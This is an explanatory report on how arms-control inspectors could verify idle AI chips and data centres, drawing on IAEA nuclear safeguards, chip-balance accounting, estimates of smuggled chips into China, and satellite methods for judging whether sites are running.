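# Verifying idle computing capacity and other dormant capability under arms control

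## What idle capacity is and why it matters to arms control

Verification in arms control means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. Much of that work concerns what a party is doing now. Idle capacity consists of existing plants, machines or computers that could run but are not running, and it matters because a party could start using it at short notice. Two states can comply fully with the same limit while only one of them has a second, finished plant that is switched off. That state might need only days to exceed the limit by a wide margin, while a state with nothing in reserve might need years.

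Idle chips can greatly shorten the time a state needs to violate a treaty. Suppose a treaty forbids any computation that would take 100 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. State A and State B each run 10,000 chips on permitted work, and B keeps another 100,000 in a building without electricity. Both are in full compliance. If A used all its chips for the forbidden computation, it would need 10,000 hours, or about fourteen months. B would need 909 hours, or about thirty-eight days, once its spare chips were running. This calculation assumes that eleven times as many chips finish eleven times as fast, which overstates the speed of large clusters.

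Inspectors have dealt with versions of this problem at nuclear and chemical plants for decades. For AI chips there are proposals and prototypes.

### Switched off, or busy with something else

Idle capacity is equipment that is not in use, whether it is switched off, in storage, or powered on but doing nothing. Standby is idle capacity deliberately maintained for a restart by an owner who keeps spare parts and pays the operators. A plant on standby may look like a rusting one from the road, but it poses a very different risk to a treaty partner.

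Latent capability is wider than either. It means everything a party could do with the equipment, material, software and skill it already has. A state with no idle plants can still have a great deal of it, because the state can change what its working plants are used for. An essay in War on the Rocks, citing the scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Similarly, an operator can misuse a nuclear reactor that inspectors already visit by slipping in undeclared uranium, leaving it there to turn partly into plutonium, and taking it out again.

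Inspectors need to learn less at a switched-off site than at a working one. If the host (the state under inspection) has promised to keep a site off, any sign of work there is evidence of a breach, so the inspecting party needs to know only whether the machines are running. At a working site, activity alone proves nothing, so the inspecting party has to learn what kind of work is being done, which hosts prefer to keep private. The War on the Rocks essay lists what a monitor might ask for to confirm that a training run stayed under a threshold: chip inventories, the connections between chips, how heavily the chips are used, network traffic and the workload itself. The monitor could also learn from this information how fast the host can mobilise its computing power, and a nervous host may consider revealing that latent capability worse than having no treaty.

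### The stages of a nuclear plant's retirement

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has the best-developed vocabulary for idle plants. It calls its inspections and related checks safeguards. The current edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines six phases of a facility's life: planned, under construction, in operation, shut-down, closed-down, and decommissioned for safeguards purposes.

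A shut-down facility is not operating but still contains nuclear material, and the IAEA notes that it could restart in a short time. The shutdown may be for maintenance, or it may be permanent with some material still on site. A closed-down facility has stopped operating permanently and its nuclear material has been removed. It counts as decommissioned for safeguards purposes only when the structures and equipment essential to its use have also been removed or made inoperable, so that it can no longer be used to handle or process nuclear material.

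Stern and Moran (2018), in *Safeguards for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Facilities*, divide closed-down plants into two categories. A plant closed down in a state of preservation has had its material removed but could operate again. At a plant closed down in a state of decommissioning, workers are removing the equipment. This is probably the most important distinction in the scheme for assessing the risk of a restart, since a preserved plant lacks only material, and its owner may have material elsewhere. In practice, Stern and Moran note, dismantling sometimes begins in one part of a site before all the material has left another.

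Wagman, in *Applying Nuclear Safeguards During Decommissioning*, counts over 200 nuclear facilities that had permanently shut down by March 2023. Such facilities remain subject to inspection. *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle* explains that in states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a country's peaceful nuclear material, obligations last until the International Atomic Energy Agency has determined that the plant is decommissioned.

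The word "permanently" deserves some suspicion because it describes an intention, which a new government may change. Inspectors can check physical facts. Wagman says safeguards at a retiring plant aim to confirm that all the nuclear material has gone to a known location and that all the essential equipment has been removed or made inoperable. Essential equipment means the parts a facility needs to operate, and the IAEA draws up a separate list of it for each facility while examining the design. Inspectors then carry out design information verification, comparing the layout and equipment they find with what the host has declared. Between visits, seals and cameras help preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or changed anything.

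### A matching ladder for AI chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI systems need, mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions. A cluster is a large number of these chips networked so they can work on one task. The usual unit for the size of a computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often express a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power.

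Clusters do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the chips run a model on a large body of data and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. In inference, the chips use the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Many chips can do both. Weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, so a stock of weights is also part of a state's latent capability.

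Chips interest arms controllers because they are the most physical ingredient of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas computing hardware can be detected, counted and physically controlled, and that a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The brief also reports expert estimates of what it would take to build verification into the hardware, which range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

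No treaty or agency has a scale of idleness for AI chips like the one for nuclear plants, so the right-hand half of the table below uses an unofficial one made up for comparison. Both scales start with the condition that makes a return to use hardest.

| Nuclear plant | What remains | AI chips | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decommissioned for safeguards purposes | No material; essential equipment gone or inoperable | Destroyed | Nothing usable |
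| Closed down, being dismantled | No material; some equipment | Stored in parts | Working chips, apart from their servers, network or cooling |
| Closed down, preserved | No material; equipment that could run again | Installed but unpowered | A complete cluster without electricity |
| Permanently shut down | Some material; equipment that may still be intact | Powered but unused | A cluster waiting for a job |
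| In operation | Everything | Doing permitted work | Everything, including a job |

The nuclear ladder matches computing only loosely, because it depends on material and a data centre has no equivalent of uranium. Once a plant's plutonium has gone to a known store, bringing it back means moving a physical substance past inspectors. Deleting a model's weights from a cluster achieves much less, because a copy can be sent back over a cable. Chips are also easier to move than reactors, so "stored in parts" is reassuring only while the inspecting party knows where the parts are.

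The cluster in the bottom row is doing permitted work, so it is not idle, but it may be closer to prohibited work than any of the idle ones above it. Its power and cooling are on, its staff are in place, and changing its use may mean stopping one program and starting another. A treaty that dealt only with switched-off chips would not prevent that change. The proposed solution is compute accounting, which matches the chip-hours a data centre had available against the work it declares.

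### The timeliness test

How much idle capacity matters depends on how quickly a state could put it to prohibited use. Conversion time runs from the decision to cheat until the equipment can begin prohibited work. Breakout time is conversion time plus the time needed to make a significant quantity of the prohibited item or finish the prohibited computation. State B's thirty-eight days were only the second part of its breakout time, since it would first have had to get its spare chips running.

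Two of these terms have a narrower technical sense in nuclear work. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Conversion time is how long it takes to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon. The agency estimates this at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, 1 to 3 weeks for compounds such as plutonium oxide, 1 to 3 months for material still in irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20%.

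Detection time is the time from the start of a violation until the inspecting side is confident that one has happened. (The IAEA glossary uses the phrase for something else, the time available for detecting a step towards a weapon.) Response time is what the other side then needs to do something effective about it. An arrangement for idle capacity is good enough if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

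Nobody seems to have stated this inequality as a general rule, but the concern behind it is common. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that states must be able to catch violators "quickly and reliably", or harmful violations become much more likely. The War on the Rocks essay asks whether detection under its hypothetical agreement would come "soon enough to be useful". The inequality adds response time, because even perfect detection is of little use if the breakout takes a week and the other governments need a month to agree on what to do.

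The two times in the inequality can start on different days, because breakout time starts with a decision and detection time starts with a violation. Suppose the treaty bans a certain computation but says nothing about powering up spare chips. The host can then install, connect and test everything lawfully, and by the time it breaks a rule, most of its conversion time has already passed. The inspecting side has only the remaining time to notice and respond. This is a good reason to make the restart itself a violation, so that detection time starts earlier. The IAEA guards against a similar problem by assuming in its conversion times that the necessary workshops exist, that the cheating state has tested its processes, and that the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are finished.

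"Confident" can also mean different things to different governments, and no instrument can settle how much confidence is enough. In early 1963, as the War on the Rocks essay recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests. A side that insists on near-certainty will wait longer before it calls something a violation, which lengthens its detection time.

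### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty in force limits AI computing. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue that the United States and China announced after a summit in Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese State Council's version is much the same but uses "AI" instead of "SI". Neither passage mentions limits on chips or inspections of data centres.

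The stated purpose had not moved in that direction by November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Both governments had promised to hold another exchange under the dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether officials held a formal session apart from the leaders' meeting.

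On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved unilaterally to further limit China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such export controls give neither country a right to inspect the other's clusters, whether idle or busy.

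Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the US-China relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, a treaty on idle chips is some way off. In the meantime, states could follow a lesson Baker draws from the nuclear record, where the strongest verification systems all replaced weaker ones. The lesson is to work out inspection methods early and build a partial system that states can extend quickly if they later want to.

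## Declaring and counting what has been built

An inspecting party can seal only the equipment it knows about, so it first needs a complete list. Even perfect seals on ten declared idle halls achieve very little if the host has hidden an eleventh. The host has to write the list, because nobody else knows everything it owns, and the inspectors then look for errors and omissions. They can check an entry by visiting the site, but omissions are much harder to find, because an inspector can walk through every declared site without learning that another exists.

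### The declaration of a plant

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement gives the IAEA an opening inventory of its nuclear material and a description of each nuclear facility's purpose, location, capacity and layout. Under the current rules, the state must send the first design details as soon as it decides to build a facility. Early notice helps with design information verification, because inspectors can see pipes and shielded rooms before concrete hides them. Inspectors return during operation and after closure to check that the building still matches the drawings.

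Comparing a building with its drawings can reveal hidden pipes, but it can't reveal a building that the state has concealed, so the IAEA also compares records kept by different parties. Under the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that the agency has offered states since 1997, a state describes every building on its nuclear sites, including closed-down ones. It also declares the workshops that make certain key parts, such as the rotor tubes of uranium centrifuges, and reports its exports of listed nuclear equipment. The agency can ask the importing state to confirm those exports. If a supplier reports shipping forty pumps and the buyer's declared plant has room for only thirty, inspectors can ask where the other ten are. Construction contracts and electricity connections can reveal similar discrepancies.

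Old plants are harder to account for because their past output may still be in storage. When South Africa accepted full inspections in 1991, the plant that had enriched its weapons uranium had already shut. The IAEA had to work through years of operating records to judge whether the declared uranium matched what the plant could have produced. Two years later the government disclosed that it had built six bombs and dismantled them.

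### Why count chips and not buildings

Nuclear inspectors can organise their work around buildings because reactors are large and stay in place. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips themselves.

A state could probably hide the buildings. A site with 5,000 H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work on one model, so twenty sites of 5,000 chips might do the work of one site with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to cheat would split the work this way even if it made the job 30% more expensive. Satellites can search for large sites, but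 small ones look like ordinary data centres, and each generation of chips does the same work with less electricity.

Another reason is that a list of data centres would cover far too much. In 2024 over 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI (the share is probably lower now), and some of the buildings run governments' classified networks. Even if inspectors got into such a building, they would only be looking for AI chips.

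The last reason is that the supply chain is narrow. Fewer than twenty factories matter for making AI chips, so an inspecting party can watch them all. This seems the strongest of the three reasons for chips not yet made, but it doesn't help with the millions that firms have already sold. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data centres, but they regard chips as the more reliable target. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that limits the size of training runs, also relies on tracking chips.

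Somebody has to decide what counts as an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria of US export controls, which look at a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centres. That leaves out phones and home computers, which seems safe for now because no government could secretly link enough of them to train a leading model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

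### From the factory to the rack

The count starts at the factory, where machines print many copies of a chip on each silicon wafer. Inspectors can estimate the number of working chips by multiplying the number of wafers by the copies on each and by the yield, the fraction that work. A packaging plant then joins the working processors to stacks of fast memory. Its output gives a second number that should agree with the first, and the memory supply gives a third. According to an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a shortage of this memory is the main limit on Chinese chip output, so a count of memory stacks would put a ceiling on the number of chips a factory could have finished.

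After packaging, the chips go to server makers, distributors and buyers, and become harder to trace. Serial numbers help but may not identify the buyer, as a case from November 2026 shows. Bloomberg News found loan filings for equipment at a Shanghai data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A company had pledged a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips, which require a US licence to ship to China, as security for a 96 million yuan loan. Reporters entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese firm, had assembled it. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it, or when.

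Treaty inspectors would need the legal right to make Gigabyte and every later owner of the rack answer their questions. They would also need serial numbers. A second company at the Shanghai site disclosed 32 servers without giving any, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. The same company had received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia, listed in the paperwork as "storage chassis". The loan filings cover only what the borrowers pledged, and local media describe the site as designed for up to 800,000 servers.

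Planning documents are easier to find, but they record intentions. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data centre projects whose backers hoped to install about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. By June 2025 at least seven were under construction or had won contracts for computing services, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). Reuters' *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* draws on more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures from across China. Its total includes both plans and finished installations, and it is unclear whether any chips arrived at one site in Gansu province that expected thousands. An inspecting party that treated such documents as a count of installed chips would accuse the host of hiding chips it had never managed to buy.

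Only a visit can establish what is in a building, and only if the visitors look for the right thing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a report about a broker who arranged a $120 million order of restricted chips for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff, who wanted to be sure that the equipment was properly installed.

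### A chip balance

With these records, the inspecting party can draw up a balance for the host:

chips made − exported − failed − inspected = unexplained

Imported chips go on the left with those made at home. The example below uses invented figures for a host that imports nothing. The uncertainties are ranges that the inspectors think are 90% likely to contain the true value.

| Entry | Chips | Uncertainty |
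|---|---|---|
| Made | 1,000,000 | ± 30,000 |
| Exported | 300,000 | ± 15,000 |
| Failed and scrapped | 50,000 | ± 20,000 |
| Inspected on site | 600,000 | ± 5,000 |
| Unexplained | 50,000 | ± 39,000 |

If the errors are independent, the inspectors combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 39,000. Between 11,000 and 89,000 chips are therefore missing. The imaginary treaty in the previous section forbade a computation of 100 million chip-hours. The inspectors cannot tell whether the hidden chips would need more than a year to finish it, as 11,000 would, or forty-seven days, as 89,000 would.

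The total error could be larger, because the errors may not be independent. A host that is hiding chips will understate production and overstate exports and breakages, so every error makes the number of missing chips look smaller. The four errors then add up to 70,000, and the number of missing chips could be anything from zero to 120,000.

The calculation also helps decide where to send inspectors. A perfect count at the declared sites would hardly reduce the total uncertainty, because that figure was already the most accurate. Halving the error on production would cut the total uncertainty to about 30,000. Requiring the host to keep its dead chips until someone has counted them would cut it to about 34,000, at almost no cost.

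Nuclear inspectors draw up similar balances and call the remainder "material unaccounted for". At a plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid, the remainder is rarely zero, because scales are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so a chip balance could in principle leave no remainder. Its errors come from bad records and lies.

A small balance of this kind already exists for one company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, which Epoch AI values at roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents because most were newer and faster than the H100. These chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in transit or in a warehouse. The low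 end of Epoch AI's range for this case is that none went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, though the US government put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

### The chips that crossed the border illegally

For China, smuggling is probably the most uncertain entry in the balance. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval), with a median of 660,000. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres, a practice that is generally legal.

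Epoch AI made two estimates of the same quantity, one from each end of the trade. For the first, its researchers listed every public allegation from 2024 and 2025 of chips diverted on their way to legitimate buyers or missing from where they should have been. The list comes to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from just two cases, Megaspeed's missing processors and an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors say the Supermicro employees sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that had no capacity to store or use most of them. (A treaty inspector could make the same comparison, between what a firm buys and the floor space and electricity it has.)

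The researchers then adjusted the list down for allegations that may be false or exaggerated and up for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters more, and very little evidence supports it. Their median guess is that about a quarter of the smuggling has been detected, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, while a footnote gives 10 to 60%. The method produced a median of about 530,000.

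The second estimate starts from dealers inside China. Reselling these chips is legal there, so dealers advertise, and journalists have counted them and asked about orders. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and a wider range in 2025, each normally handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer, which brought the total to about 700,000 chips. Both estimates were made by repeatedly drawing random values for every uncertain input to produce a range of possible totals.

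Averaging the two sets of draws gave the final figure, with a narrower range than either method had produced alone. Epoch AI says some of the same chips probably appear in both bodies of evidence, so the two methods are not fully independent and the range may be a little too narrow.

Other estimates offer only limited confirmation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI modelled its dealer estimate on CNAS's method. In July 2025, RCR Wireless reported a much lower estimate from US officials of around 25,000 restricted chips in China.

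### What the range does to a baseline

A baseline is the agreed starting inventory from which inspectors measure later changes. Epoch AI's alleged cases equal about a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or made at home, which puts those legitimate sources at around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the estimated range for smuggling gives a total between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million at the end of 2025. If China had declared 1.5 million, the declaration could have been complete, or it could have omitted as much as 1.3 million, nearly half the country's stock. Outsiders could not have determined how much was missing, even by inspecting the declared 1.5 million in detail.

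Estimates of the total stock are no more precise. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips used remotely abroad. One writer counted supply and another worked back from what Chinese models need, and they got nearly the same answer, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. ServerNews reports that by October 2026 the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, of which about 1 million was foreign computing power that Chinese users reach over the internet. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on who declares those rented chips. The state where the chips are located is the sensible choice, because inspectors can count them there, but this brings third countries such as Malaysia into what might have been a deal between two powers.

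The government of a country that receives smuggled chips may know about them. At the Shanghai site, one of the lenders that accepted restricted equipment as security belonged to a local government agency. The wide range in the smuggling estimate mostly reflects what American analysts do not know. If a treaty let the host country declare smuggled chips without penalty or confiscation, it might declare much of the stock. Washington would have to accept the precedent of excusing smuggling, and the estimate would still be too imprecise to show that the declaration was complete.

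### How much of the stock inspectors could reach

The most optimistic published figures come from the AI Futures Project. Its scenario *AI 2040* recommends a verified deal between the United States and China, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips are in data centres that are too large and use too much power to hide, and officials would trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. (The blog's author wrote some of the scenario's text, so this account is not independent.) Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give a figure of about 99% in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers. That figure describes the computing power in large data centres that states could declare, not the share that inspectors would find if a state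 lied.

The size of the remainder depends heavily on whether the percentage refers to the world's chips or China's. Epoch AI equates its 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents with about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of some 22 million, and 1.5% of that is 330,000. Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone. If China's stock is 2 million, 1.5% is only 30,000, and inspectors would have to find at least 95% of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median case to get the remainder that low.

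Customer records would be least useful for those chips, because the seller's records end with a front company in another country. The estimate therefore looks reasonable if the host cooperates but optimistic if it does not. The AI Futures Project does allow for cheating with the remainder, and calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

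The remainder can also matter more over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. A gap in the baseline that seems tolerable when the parties sign could therefore become serious even if the host acquires no more chips.

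### Innocent reasons for idle chips

A complete list will contain a lot of idle equipment, most of which may be idle for ordinary commercial reasons. The most common reason in the United States is probably a lack of electricity. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said in a late 2025 interview that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Data centre projects can wait a long time for permits and grid connections. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At Scher and Thiergart's rate of 6 megawatts for 5,000 chips, a data centre of that size would hold about 83,000 H100s, almost as many as the idle stock that made State B dangerous in the previous section.

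That cost gives inspectors a rough way to judge whether a cluster is idle for an innocent reason. An owner losing $1.4 million a day will be pressing the utility for power and will have the correspondence to show it. A finished cluster that stays idle for a year when power and customers are available is more suspicious.

In China, the problem has more often been that construction outpaced demand. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* noted in July 2025 that construction was continuing although demand for AI computing had slowed. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) calls the country's allocation of AI chips to companies inefficient and lists it among the wasteful parts of its industrial policy. When local officials pay for a data centre because the national plan favours AI, the chips may end up far from anyone who wants to use them. Other projects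 have too few chips. Those that Reuters examined in November 2026 faced delays and costly redesigns around domestic chips as export controls tightened, so a hall may be half empty because the hardware planned for it will never arrive.

Regulation can also leave chips unused in warehouses. In April 2025, the US government restricted the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. Anyone counting idle chips that spring would have found many that were idle for innocent reasons.

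Having a good reason to leave chips idle doesn't make them slower to convert, so these chips should be declared with all the others. The declaration could include the owner's reason for leaving each batch idle and the date it expects to switch the chips on. If the owner is waiting for a grid connection, inspectors can check this with the utility. If the date keeps slipping even though the substation next door is finished, they have reason to inspect that site first.

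## Telling from outside whether a site is running

An operating site sheds heat. A nuclear reactor produces heat by splitting atoms, and AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a data centre drawing 100 megawatts must shed nearly 100 megawatts of heat. The heat leaves as warm air, water vapour or warm water. A working site also draws current through its substations, may burn fuel in generators, and brings in staff and deliveries. An idle site does much less of all this, so an inspecting party can look for these signs between visits, or before it has any right to visit.

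Satellite images are good evidence that a large site exists and fair evidence that it is running. They provide almost no evidence of what a data centre's chips are computing.

### Reading the Yongbyon reactor

Yongbyon is North Korea's main nuclear complex. Its small gas-cooled reactor, which North Korea restarted in 2003 after a long freeze, makes plutonium for weapons. IAEA inspectors have had no access since April 2009, so outsiders rely heavily on satellites.

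At full power, North Korea's gas-cooled reactor produces somewhat over 20 megawatts of heat. The gas carries the heat from the core to boilers, steam from the boilers drives a turbine, and cooling water condenses the steam. Until 2008 that water was cooled in a tower, and a white plume above the tower was a strong sign that the reactor was on. North Korea blew up the tower in June 2008 as part of a disarmament deal and later used river water for cooling. Analysts now look for steam escaping from the turbine building and water flowing from the outlet into the river. In winter they also look for an ice-free patch of river, or a roof where snow melts sooner than on nearby roofs.

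Steam rising beside the reactor hall in late August 2013 was some of the first public evidence that the reactor had been restarted again. The IAEA saw no signs of operation from December 2018 until July 2021, when cooling water began to flow again.

Each sign can have other explanations. Engineers run water through the pipes to test the pumps, and a reactor needs cooling for some time after shutdown because its fuel is still radioactive. A single image shows only one moment, and cloud can hide the site for days. Analysts therefore look for several signs over many weeks and check that they occur in a plausible order. Workers have to shut the reactor down to replace its fuel, and a separate plant then dissolves the used fuel to extract plutonium. The coal-fired boiler house that supplies this plant ran for about five months in 2021, which the IAEA considered consistent with processing a full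 load of fuel. Dissolving used fuel also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments downwind can sometimes detect.

Water temperature helps show whether a reactor is running, because pumps can move cold water through a reactor that is off. In October 2023 the IAEA saw a strong flow of water from a newer, larger reactor at Yongbyon. In December it reported that the water was warm, which suggested that a nuclear chain reaction had started. The agency added that it could not confirm the reactor's status without access.

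### Why a centrifuge hall is harder

A centrifuge plant enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, which takes very little energy. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon with what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. Satellites had photographed the building many times, but outside analysts had not publicly identified it as an enrichment plant.

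Hecker's hosts claimed a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment. Modern centrifuge plants use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. Even at twice that rate, the centrifuge hall would have drawn about 90 kilowatts on average, less than 0.5% of the heat output of the old reactor nearby. Gaseous diffusion, the method that centrifuges replaced, uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit and would have drawn over 2 megawatts for the same output.

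From outside, analysts have to rely on indirect signs such as cooling units on a wall, trucks that could carry uranium cylinders, and extensions to the building. Many ordinary factories have all of these. In 2018 American researchers publicly identified a large building at Kangson, near Pyongyang, as a probable enrichment plant. Two years later Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, argued that it looked more like a workshop for making machine parts. Evidence that the building was in use could not have settled this disagreement about its purpose.

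### A ceiling on a data centre's power

A large data centre uses roughly a thousand times as much power as Hecker's centrifuge hall, and most of the equipment that supplies and cools it stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group estimates a site's power from satellite images. Its analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation, a combination that sets AI data centres apart from warehouses. They work out how much heat each cooling unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculate

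IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the power that the computing equipment uses. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The analysts then multiply IT power by about 1.2 for very large companies such as Google, or 1.4 for most other owners, to get the whole site's peak demand.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same number. Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects a given figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, and it reached that accuracy partly by tuning its model on sites where it already had other evidence. The model can also be badly wrong if analysts misidentify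 the type of cooling. When they mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The same factor makes any count of chips rough. If analysts estimate that a site can draw 140 megawatts, the range runs from 100 to 196 megawatts. At Scher and Thiergart's rate of power per chip, the site could hold from 83,000 to 163,000 H100s. Epoch AI usually also has to infer the chip model from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

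Substations and generators give separate limits, since a site cannot use more electricity than it can import or generate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies this method to Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. The local utility had said that one new substation there would supply 150 megawatts (it later said 142). Satellite images showed another of about the same size, which suggested a similar capacity, and the utility's plans confirmed 150. With 8 megawatts from an older substation, the total came to 300. Epoch AI's estimate from the cooling equipment was much wider, at roughly 200 to 500 megawatts. The substation method worked well here because the utility had published the capacity of a neighbouring substation, which a secretive host might not do.

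Backup generators are a weaker guide. Air-quality permits list their capacity, and owners often install enough to run the whole site in a power cut, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly install less.

All these methods estimate what a site could use, not what it is using. The Federation of American Scientists notes that an image can show how many fans a cooling tower has but not how fast they turn. A data centre with 300 megawatts of cooling might be using all of it or none, but the inspecting party can still work out from that capacity how large a cluster the host could run there.

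### Fans, vapour and heat

Analysts look for smaller clues that a building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Epoch AI judged Building 1 operational in June 2025 because it looked complete and some of its fans showed these smears. In March 2026 there seemed to be vapour above Building 1's cooling towers but none above Building 4's, where a crane was still at work. By May, Building 4 had turning fans and parked cars, and Epoch AI counted it as operational too.

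Moving fans do not prove that chips are working. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* records motion smears on a few fans at an unfinished site in Alabama but still counts the site's computing power as zero. Builders run cooling systems before the servers arrive, often using banks of electric heaters to imitate the heat they will give off. A host that wanted to exaggerate its strength could do the same, though heating an empty hall for months would be expensive.

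Cars are even weaker evidence that a site is running. The Federation of American Scientists says they show only that staff are probably on site, and considers ordinary satellite images better suited to tracking construction than operation. Such images can show that a builder's claims are wrong. In April 2025 the developer of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August.

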